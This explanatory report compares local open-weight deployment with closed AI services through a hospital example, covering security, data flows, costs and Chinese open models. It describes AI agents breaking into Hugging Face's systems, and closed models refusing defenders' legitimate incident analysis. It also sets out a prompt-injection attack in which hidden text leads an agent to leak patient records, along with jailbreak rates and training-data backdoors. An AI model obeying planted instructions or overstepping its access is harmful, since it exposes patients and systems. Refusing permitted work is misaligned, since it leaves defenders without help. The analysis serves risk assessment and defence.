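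Misconfigured servers are common. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, accepts connections only from its own machine by default and doesn't ask for a password. A user who changes one setting to let colleagues connect may open it to the whole internet. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama machines in 130 countries over roughly ten months. Many were on home internet connections, so the count is weak evidence of how common the problem is in hospitals. Nearly half of the machines had models listed as able to use outside tools. Strangers who reach an exposed server can use the model, though they can't necessarily read other people's requests. If a hospital has connected the model to its patient database, they may be able to query that too.

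Even a correctly configured server needs regular updates. In August 2025 Wiz described a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's software for serving models, that let an attacker without a password take complete control of the server. The attacker could then steal the models, read the data passing through and change the answers. Nvidia published a fix the same day. A closed vendor would fix such a flaw once for all its customers, but each hospital running its own server must notice the announcement and install the update itself.

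A downloaded model can itself be dangerous, because files in an older format called pickle can contain code that runs when someone loads them. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code hidden this way, which the platform's scanner had missed. The code connected the victim's computer to the attacker's. A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers and can't run code, and OpenAI used it for gpt-oss. Some other models still come with their own program files, which a careful user would read before running. Downloading from the developer's official page is also safer, because anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name.

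Agents pose the most serious risk of a leak because they can send data out without anyone breaking into the server. Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when a model can read private data, sees text written by strangers and can send information out. At OpenAI's 2025 developer day, Willison warned that the company's new tools for connecting agents to private data created this problem.

In the hospital, an attacker might send a referral letter with an instruction in tiny white text for any AI system that reads it to look up other patients and add their details to a web address. When the agent opens the letter to summarise it, it may follow the instruction because it can't reliably distinguish the attacker's instructions from the doctor's. It would look up the patients and visit the address with its web tool, and the attacker would read the data from their own website's log. In June 2025, researchers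 at Aim Security demonstrated this type of attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could trigger it without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

Copilot is a closed, hosted product, but running the model on the hospital's own servers wouldn't have prevented the attack and might have made it easier. OpenAI reported in its model card that gpt-oss was generally worse than o4-mini at following the developer's instructions when other text contradicted them. The effective defence is to block the server's outgoing connections. A hospital can do this with a local model but not with an API, which needs a connection to work. The local model then loses web search. OpenAI's health-data terms impose a similar limit on American customers, since they cover its web search only when the tool reads stored pages rather than the live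 internet.

### Where the data goes and where the weights come from

Whether using a Chinese model sends data to China depends on where the model runs. DeepSeek stores data from its own app and API on servers in China. But a German hospital that downloads R1's weights and runs them on its own server sends DeepSeek nothing by default. The weights are a list of numbers and can't open a network connection. Only the surrounding software can, and the hospital chooses that software. If the hospital used an American model through an API instead, it would send the patient records it processed to an American company.

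The model's training does travel with the weights. On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the US government centre that later helped test Kimi K3, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It compared them with American ones that included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss. Three of its findings matter to someone running the weights locally:

- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In simulated tests, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.
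- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

The hijacking result matters most for the patient record, because the referral letter attack relies on the model obeying planted instructions. The jailbreak result matters less to the hospital, which isn't trying to misuse its own model, than to the public. Political bias would rarely affect a medical summary, though it would matter to a newspaper or a school.

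CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, and the secretary of commerce used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements are still specific enough to be useful, but they cover models from 2025. CAISI's more recent tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 dealt mainly with the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a hospital can learn little from them about how those models would handle its data.

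In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found a flaw in R1 by running its weights directly, without DeepSeek's service, and asking the model to write thousands of pieces of software. With neutral requests, 19% of the code had serious security weaknesses. When the request said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of the model's political training. An ordinary buyer would probably not have found the flaw, because the code looks normal and the trigger is unrelated to programming.

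A developer or an outsider could also plant such a weakness on purpose. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a secret phrase. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This behaviour was harmless, and more dangerous behaviour may be harder to plant. No researcher appears to have shown a deliberate backdoor in a leading Chinese open-weight model, but nobody can rule one out without the training data. The same is true of gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer.

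Users of an open model can at least try to fix the problems they find. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors. Customers of a closed model can only report a bias and hope the vendor removes it. A hospital without machine-learning staff can do little more with an open model, though it can use the corrections others publish.

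### Keeping access to the model

Holding the weights also prevents the vendor from refusing a request, changing the model or switching it off. People often confuse this benefit with privacy.

Hugging Face needed this in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. Its staff had to analyse the attack data to work out what had happened, but leading American models declined to help because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. This account comes from Reuters, as relayed by Chen, Tao and Chen's *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported the refusal and the switch on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. ChinaTechNews' *Washington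 Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) places the switch after the disclosure.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reason to publicise the story. But the refusals fit what closed vendors say about their safeguards. Anthropic built Fable 5 to block some questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Forrester cites the company's estimate that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most customers would barely notice, but it might happen in nearly every session for a security team responding to an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer approved defenders more access, which doesn't help a company that hasn't applied before the attack begins. Running a model on its own machines also lets a company analyse an attack without sending the evidence, which often contains passwords, to an outside vendor.

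The qualities that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face for legitimate work, including its weak safeguards, also make it useful to attackers, as AISI's tests showed.

Governments can cut off a closed model too, as the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic launched them. American customers also lost access, though the order didn't target them. The loss was temporary, and Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models with special data rules, shows Fable 5 as generally available again by November. Customers who had just begun to try the new models could go back to older ones. An order covering a model they had built their work around for a year would have done much more damage.

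Commercial disputes can have the same effect. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the programming tools company Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic didn't want to supply a competitor.

A customer needs open weights for this kind of control but doesn't have to run them locally. If a hosting company drops the model or closes, the customer can move to another host or download the weights. Third-party hosting with a saved copy of the weights may be enough for a business that cares more about continuity than secrecy. The hospital needs local deployment only if it also wants to keep the record away from everyone else.

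### What closed vendors offer instead

Closed vendors wanted to keep customer data for longer because they had found that attackers spread their work over many requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question looks harmless on its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and bad for business, but considered it essential for catching such attacks.

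OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Requests and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across that stored material. If they find one, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the problem but not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share the evidence, for example to appeal a ban.

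"Zero data retention" now means that OpenAI's staff can't read the data, but a copy still exists for automated checks. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said the copy is necessary because a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI adds a safety layer that detects misuse without keeping company data") reports Gogia's view that the scheme shifts investigation to the customer. A large bank can probably do that work, but a small clinic would find it hard to judge an alert about its own account.

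In September Anthropic announced a similar plan in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own keys, and warnings go directly to its own staff. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, many of which couldn't accept the 30-day rule. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. While Anthropic introduces the system in stages, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention for their own internal work, though Anthropic may withdraw this arrangement.

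These plans deal with stored data. At its developer day on 29 September, OpenAI also addressed data in use. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) (roughly, "A record of OpenAI's annual launch event"), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), lists OpenAI Private Intelligence among the launches. Private Intelligence has two parts. The first is zero retention with Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI now describes in its developer documentation. The second, Private Inference, is meant to stop OpenAI from seeing the customer's data even while the model is processing it.

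Private Inference relies on confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a section of its memory encrypted so that the machine's owner can't read it. In a typical system, the processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The customer's computer checks the signature and confirms that the software is the expected version before sending the patient record, which is encrypted so that it can be opened only inside the protected section. The model processes the record there, and the system encrypts the answer before sending it back. Because of this check, a vendor can't quietly add a program that saves copies. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes OpenAI's version in these general terms.

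OpenAI began testing private inference with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026 and has published no price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) ("OpenAI tests 'private inference'"). Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems, according to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, which argues that a provider that can't read its customers' requests can't be made to hand them over. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an open-source effort to do the same for any closed model. If OpenAI's version works as intended, the company would have no readable data to preserve under an order like Wang's.

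The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the companies that run the network and the systems that monitor for abuse, according to the same essay. In October 2025 university researchers showed that the hardware's protections can also be broken. Their attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between the processor and the memory. They extracted the keys that Intel chips use to prove they are secure, and other secret keys from inside the protected memory of AMD machines. An attacker needs physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals but not a dishonest employee at the data centre or a government that can order the operator to cooperate.

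Private Inference could give the German hospital nearly the secrecy of local deployment, with a much better model than any it could run itself. It might also be safer than a local server that the hospital's staff don't have time to update. But the product is still a trial for selected customers, and OpenAI can withdraw it or the model behind it at any time, while the copy of gpt-oss on the hospital's server would keep working.

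## Whether running the model locally is cheaper

The German hospital might accept the extra security work if running gpt-oss locally also saved money. It pays no licence fee and no charge per token. But it needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model, power, cooling, and someone to install, update and fix the software. When a better model comes out, staff have to test it and move the hospital's tools over. An API customer pays for all of this in the price of each token.

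Idle capacity is the easiest cost to overlook. The hospital's machine costs almost as much when idle as when busy, whereas an API customer pays nothing when it sends no requests.

### The cost of a million tokens

A simple formula shows how much idle capacity matters:

cost per million tokens = *H* × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × *r* × *u*)

*H* is the hourly cost of the machine, *r* is the number of tokens it processes per second at full load, and *u* is the share of that capacity the organisation uses. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

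For example, if a machine costs $2.50 an hour and can process 2,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost about $0.69 when the machine is used half the time. At 5% use they cost about $6.94, because the machine does a tenth of the work for the same money.

People tend to overestimate *u*, because a machine can be busy all day and still use little of its capacity. A GPU has to read the model's active weights from memory to produce each token, but it can use one reading to serve many requests at once, so serving a second user costs very little extra. The benchmark page *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025) reports that two of Nvidia's older data-centre chips running gpt-oss-120b produced 97 tokens a second for a single user and 1,674 in total for 128 simultaneous users. One person using the machine without a break would therefore use about 6% of its capacity.

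According to SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*, one H100 processes 8,973 tokens a second while giving each user 50 tokens a second. The total includes both input and output tokens, in requests of about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price and speed, a million tokens cost $0.09 if the GPU is fully used, $0.18 at half use and $1.83 at 5%.

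Both the rental price and the speed vary. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October one index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Speed varies even more, depending on the work. If each user wants 200 tokens a second instead of 50, the H100's total falls to 2,558 tokens a second and the cost at full use rises to $0.32. Very long documents slow it further. Wizwand's *Text Generation Throughput on 64K Serving Scenario (Single H100 GPU)*, which tracks published results, lists gpt-oss-120b at only 200 to 300 tokens a second. A smaller model derived from it, with 88 billion parameters, reached 800 in the same test, so open weights can reduce costs by allowing such modifications.

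### What hosts and closed vendors charge

API vendors charge separately for input and output, so the table also gives a combined price based on SemiAnalysis's mix of eight input tokens per output token. The gpt-oss prices come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list and ModelIndex.ai's *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026). overfeed.news' *openai/gpt-oss-20b price rises on OpenRouter* (2026) gives the prices of the two cheapest closed models, ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.1 Terra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives the price of GPT-6.1 Terra, and Inferse (2026) gives the price of GPT-6.1 Sol.

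**Price per million tokens**

| Service | Input | Output | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b hosted by Amazon in Sydney | $0.15 | $0.62 | $0.21 |
| gpt-oss-120b hosted by CloudGPU | $0.135 | $0.54 | $0.18 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | $0.05 | $0.40 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (closed, mid-range) | $1.00 | $5.00 | $1.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $2.89 |

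A rented H100 has to be about 44% busy to match Amazon's price and 63% busy to match GPT-6 Luna's. It can't match GPT-5 nano's price even at full use. It has to be only about 6% busy to match GPT-6.1 Terra's price, but Terra is a much stronger model, so that comparison is fair only for work that gpt-oss-120b does well enough.

Some hosts charge far less than Amazon. In May 2026, LLM Reference listed gpt-oss-120b on OpenRouter at $0.04 for input and $0.18 for output, or about $0.05 for the same mix. That is less than the rented H100 costs at full use.

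A host can charge so little partly because it pools customers whose busy hours differ, which keeps *u* high. It may also have better chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* puts the cost at $0.011 per million tokens on the MI355X, a newer AMD chip, against $0.036 on the H100. Both figures assume full use and the low hourly costs of a very large cloud company.

### How much use pays for a machine

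An organisation that buys its own machine avoids paying for a rental company's profit. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 costs a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud services, $1.17 an hour, or about $854 a month. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* explains that this kind of figure is the cost of owning the chip. A hospital buying a single machine would pay more, so the volumes below are the least it would need.

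The last column adds $1,500 a month for staff, which assumes about a tenth of an engineer's time at $180,000 a year.

**Monthly volume above which an owned H100 is cheaper**

| Alternative | Machine only | Machine and staff |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b hosted by Amazon | 4.1 billion tokens | 11.4 billion |
| GPT-5 nano | 9.6 billion | More than one H100 can process |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.9 billion | 16.3 billion |
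| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 billion | 0.8 billion |

One H100 running at full capacity all month could process about 23.6 billion tokens. At 9,000 tokens a request, 11.4 billion tokens is about 1.27 million requests a month. An office that works eight hours a day for 20 days a month uses its machine for at most 22% of the month, or about 5 billion tokens. That is barely enough to beat Amazon's price if staff time is free, and far too little if staff time is counted. An organisation could run non-urgent work overnight, but Amazon halves its price for such jobs.

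A hospital that needs the model to stay available when a machine fails also needs a second machine, which doubles the hardware cost without getting more work done.

### Savings from the model and savings from the machine

People who say that open models save money often combine two savings, one from using a cheaper model and the other from running it on their own hardware. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones and found that the cheapest open model of similar ability completed a task for about a fifth of the closed model's cost. The saving is smaller among the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. A customer can get the savings in both reports through a hosting company, without buying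 a machine.

Suppose the hospital summarises 1,000 patient records a day, each about 8,000 tokens long, and gets back 1,000 tokens each time. That makes 270 million tokens a month, which would cost:

- about $780 with GPT-6.1 Sol
- about $390 with GPT-6.1 Terra
- about $56 with gpt-oss-120b on Amazon's servers
- about $39 with GPT-6 Luna
- about $2,150 with gpt-oss-120b on a rented H100, before staff

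Moving from Terra to a hosted copy of gpt-oss-120b saves the hospital 86%. Running the same model on the hospital's own H100 would cost about $2,100 a month more than the hosted copy, because the hospital would use only about 1% of the machine's capacity. It might reasonably pay that to keep the records private.

A smaller machine would waste less. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) reports that a $6,699 MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory runs gpt-oss-120b at up to 79 tokens a second. Spread over three years, the laptop costs about $186 a month, which is more than three times the price of the hosted copy but far less than the cost of an H100. Writing 30,000 summaries at that speed would take about 105 hours, plus the time to read the records. If a doctor already has such a laptop for other work, the extra cost is little more than electricity,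 and local use may be the cheapest choice.

For these amounts of work, open weights save money mainly because any company may host them. Amazon, CloudGPU and others sell the same model, so none of them can charge much more than the cost of running it. But the cheapest closed models now compete on price too. GPT-6 Luna costs less than either of the gpt-oss-120b services in the table and accepts about eight times as much text at once.

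### What the studies assumed

Studies of self-hosting reach different results mostly because they make different assumptions. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) calculated how long it would take to recover the hardware cost for each of nine open models. For gpt-oss-120b, they assumed two A100 chips at $15,000 each, electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and a speed of 220 tokens a second. On those assumptions, the hardware would pay for itself in 3.9 months compared with using Claude 4 Opus and in 30.9 months compared with using GPT-5.

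Several of their assumptions favour buying hardware. They counted only the chips as hardware and left out staff and maintenance costs, which they suggest for future work. They also assumed that the organisation would keep the machine fully loaded throughout its working hours. They assumed two output tokens for each input token, which makes the API look expensive because vendors charge more for output, whereas summarising records involves far more reading than writing.

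Their comparison also leaves out the option of running the same model on someone else's server. At Amazon's prices, the roughly 139 million tokens a month they assign to the two A100s would cost about $65, compared with about $21 for the electricity to run the model locally. The hardware would therefore save $44 a month and take more than 57 years to pay for itself.

On the other hand, their speed is probably too low. If the two chips produced 1,674 tokens a second, as in the measurement with 128 users, they would repay their cost in about four months against GPT-5 and a little over five years against Amazon's hosted copy. But the organisation would need 128 people sending requests at once, and each would get only about 13 tokens a second. An organisation with little traffic could also buy one chip instead of two, since gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB chip.

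Pan and colleagues found that running a model locally paid off fastest for models of about 30 billion parameters, the same class as Muse Glimmer. These models run on a $2,000 gaming card, which paid for itself within about three months compared with any of the closed models. Payback is again much slower when the alternative is a hosted open model. Amazon's American price for Google's Gemma 4 31B is $0.14 for input and $0.40 for output, and at that price the card would take nearly seven years to pay for itself.

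Other writers reach different answers because they expect different amounts of use. Vivant (2026), in *Serveur GPU vs API*, estimates that a GPU server for a French local authority would pay for itself in about two years. He acknowledges that he is betting on public bodies using AI more and more. Udinmwen (2026), in *AMD battles cloud AI, and the break-even point will shock casual buyers*, writes that an office machine with two AMD graphics cards is cheaper than ChatGPT only above a certain monthly volume of use. A team that buys one too early could lose more than $5,000 a year.

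In programming, the cost comparison depends on the quality of the model as much as the volume of use. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from a benchmarking project at the Belgian research institute imec, reports how models performed on 64 coding tasks using self-hosted machines, rented hardware and commercial APIs. The leading closed model solved 40 tasks, while a model small enough for a single GPU solved about a third. The large open model GLM-5.2 matched the closed one but needed a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. That server could handle 24 programming sessions at once.

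Those eight chips cost about $76 an hour to rent at late November's price. If all 24 sessions are busy around the clock, each costs about $3 an hour. If developers use them for only 160 hours a month, each hour of use costs over $14. The same project later tested Kimi K3, which solved 86.4% of the tasks but took about eight times as long as Anthropic's Claude Code. Some of the tasks may have been in K3's training data. aistack's advice on buying GPUs was "Probably not to save money", but it said that keeping data in the building and avoiding a vendor's usage limits could be good reasons to buy them.

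### Prices since the summer of 2026

Whether buying hardware saves money depends partly on future API prices, because the buyer pays now for work that an API customer will pay for later. If API prices fall, the buyer saves less than expected.

OpenAI's prices have mostly fallen. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, cost $4 for input and $20 for output, and GPT-6.1 Sol launched at half that in late September. A buyer who had planned around the older price would need to run twice as much work on the same machine to justify buying it. But overfeed.news' *OpenAI raises prices for GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss-20b on OpenRouter* (2026) reported a 10% rise for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenRouter in November. Subscribers can also get less for the same price. Novaknown reports that OpenAI halved the usage included in its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, and argues from this that people will eventually prefer to own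 their machines.

Hosted open models don't always get cheaper either. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first rise in the list price of an open model. But DeepSeek's customers can move to other companies that host the same weights. Prices at the hosts can also change quickly. The hosts, not OpenAI, set the price of gpt-oss-20b, and its input price on OpenRouter moved between $0.017 and $0.075 per million tokens in November alone.

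A host can also stop offering a model. Doubleword, a hosting company, shut down its gpt-oss-120b service on 30 October and recommended DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a replacement, or Gemma 4 31B for customers who need an American model.

Hardware has become more expensive because data centres and desktop machines for running AI compete for the same memory chips. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) cites a Framework desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, which launched at $1,999 in February 2025 and cost $2,459 by January 2026. Hosted prices held steady or fell while hardware prices rose, so a new buyer has to run more work on the machine than before to recover its cost. Someone who bought a machine before the shortage is better off, and could probably resell it for more than they expected.

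### Why developers hesitate to deploy open models

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of developers using open models had them in production, meaning in a live product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Part of this gap may come from developers trying open models because they're free to download, with no firm plan to deploy them.

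Mozilla also asked what developers found difficult about open models. Among 1,411 respondents, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs, the most common answer. Another 24% named maintenance and updates, 23% the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling, and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough, and 12% reported no major challenge. These answers cover both hosted and local use of open models.

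Cost was the most common complaint about open models, but it doesn't seem to be why developers stop using them. Mozilla found that developers who had stopped named cost about as often as those who still used open models, but were more likely to name operational problems. For someone deciding whether to run a model locally, staff time therefore deserves at least as much attention as the price of the GPU.

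Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has an interest in this subject. It has long campaigned for open software, and in announcing the findings it urges developers to own their AI instead of renting it. Mozilla also writes in the report that a "case that hides its weak points is an advertisement", and the production gap is one weak point it had little reason to exaggerate.

Large companies put open models into production about as often as small ones, even though they can afford the staff and have enough work to keep a machine busy. The rate is between 53% and 57% at every company size. For closed models, it is 54% at small businesses and 73% at large companies. SlashData concludes that money and expertise alone won't close the gap and that open models need better tools for hosting, upgrades and maintenance. Large companies may also find it easier to sign a contract with a closed vendor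 that takes responsibility for keeping the service running.

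## Whether these releases win users from Chinese models

In 2025 OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would give developers and countries a reason to build on American technology. Chinese models have gained users much faster since then. But their lead might have grown even more without gpt-oss, so this alone doesn't show that the release failed.

### The Chinese models of late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest of the leading Chinese models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. *China* (2026), a briefing from the risk consultancy AKE Group, reports that independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several composite tests in July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights, and Mozilla treats it as an open model in its September report.

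K3 is closer to the best closed models on some tasks than on others. In Mozilla's figures, which come mostly from the developers' own tests, K3 scores 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8. On GDPval-AA, where graders compare pieces of professional work, Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points. Under the usual formula for Elo, a rating system from chess, that lead means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

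DeepSeek V4's main attraction is its price. It comes in a Pro version and a cheaper Flash version, and other companies host the weights. The Pro version handles very long texts poorly. It succeeded 41% of the time when asked to find several facts scattered through a million tokens, compared with 89% for Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The US government considers Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that anyone could download it in October. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies but doesn't by itself stop Americans from downloading what those companies publish.

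Alibaba's Qwen family, now at version 3.8, competes through variety. The Qwen3 generation alone had 66 models, some small enough for a phone. A buyer still needs to check each new release, because a developer that usually publishes weights may not publish the next set. Mozilla's September charts have one label for models whose developers have promised weights but not released them, and another for models whose licence Mozilla couldn't confirm.

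Some newer Chinese models also have stricter licences than R1, requiring large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China.

gpt-oss-120b can no longer compete with these models on ability. It fits on one GPU, whereas K3 would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits per weight. But newer models fit on one GPU too. In September the best of them was 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, while gpt-oss-120b had been 39 points behind Claude Opus 5 on a 2026 version of the same index.

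### How far open models trail closed ones

On 1 September 2026, the best open model was five points behind the best closed one on Epoch AI's index. The average gap is eight points, which Epoch AI equates to about four months of progress. Mozilla estimated a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. By Mozilla's estimate, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up if both trends continued.

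That condition is doubtful, because the gap widens again whenever a closed developer releases a much better model. OpenAI released Astra two days after the date of Mozilla's comparison.

American open models trail Chinese open models. Lambert and Brand (2026) date the Chinese lead in *The ATOM Report* to December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 overtook the best American open model on Arena, a site where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. The release of gpt-oss-120b didn't end that lead. In November 2026, five weeks after Meta published Muse Spark Open, the House committees still concluded that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance customers want.

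Lambert and Brand point out that people choosing among open models tend to take the best one, so a small gap in quality can matter a great deal. A customer who already pays OpenAI may stay out of habit or because of a contract, but someone choosing a free download has much less reason to accept a weaker model.

### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Chinese developers turned to open weights when they were well behind. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* goes back to the autumn of 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China and, a month later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's open models, so American weights helped create the competition that gpt-oss was meant to counter.

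Publishing weights also helps a Chinese company reach foreign customers who distrust it, because they can run the model without sending the company any data. An American company with a trusted hosted service has less need to offer that.

*Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which bring more adoption (Luong, 2026). By March 2026, developers had derived more than 100,000 models from Qwen. OpenAI had described the same network effect in its policy post, but as a contest America could still win.

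In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) also cite lower training costs, national prestige and a wish to undermine the income of closed American labs as reasons. Lambert attributed the last of these motives to OpenAI when it released gpt-oss. It makes more sense for a Chinese company, which has little income from Western customers to lose.

Observers disagree about how much the Chinese government directs all this. The House committees call open weights a deliberate state strategy. They cite the State Council's instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees also say state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals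 Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that the State Council's "AI+" plan called for helping developing countries build up their AI abilities.

The "AI+" plan dates from August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek published R1, so it can't be the reason for that release. The state seems to have adopted and funded a practice that already suited the companies. This affects the competition for users because a company that publishes for its own commercial reasons will also stop when those reasons weaken.

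They may already be weakening. DeepSeek's price rise in August, the stricter licences, and Moonshot's decision to sell subscriptions to K3 before publishing its weights all fit the committees' view that the money-making phase has begun.

### What the counts measure

Nobody can count the users of open-weight models directly, because a copy run privately sends no usage data to anyone. Researchers rely on several indirect measures instead, each of which misses a different group of users.

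| Measure | Chinese models' position | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones | Copies from other sites, and how much anyone uses a copy |
| New derived models | 70% of those published in February 2026 | Fine-tuned models that companies keep private |
| Tokens sent through OpenRouter | 72.7% of open-model tokens in January 2026 | Local deployment and direct contracts with hosts |
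| Surveys and inquiries | No reliable percentage | Models inside other products, which a company may not know it uses |

The first three rows come from Lambert and Brand, who tracked about 1,500 language models. Lambert campaigns for more investment in open models, so a finding that American ones are far behind helps his case. But Hugging Face and OpenRouter supplied data for the work, and the measures agree with one another.

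Downloads are the easiest measure to misread because Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds 8,760 downloads in a year, while a bank that downloads gpt-oss-120b once and serves 10,000 employees adds one. Repeated requests raise the counts of small models most. Models below 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all tracked downloads, and six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads in February 2026 as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

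Derived models are better evidence of commitment because someone has to fine-tune the original and publish the result. Lambert and Brand exclude format conversions and models with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share of new derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

OpenRouter measures actual use, but its customers are probably more sensitive to price and more willing to experiment than a typical company, because they chose a marketplace where switching models is easy. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens that Tunguz could assign to an open or closed model. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most tokens in August were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

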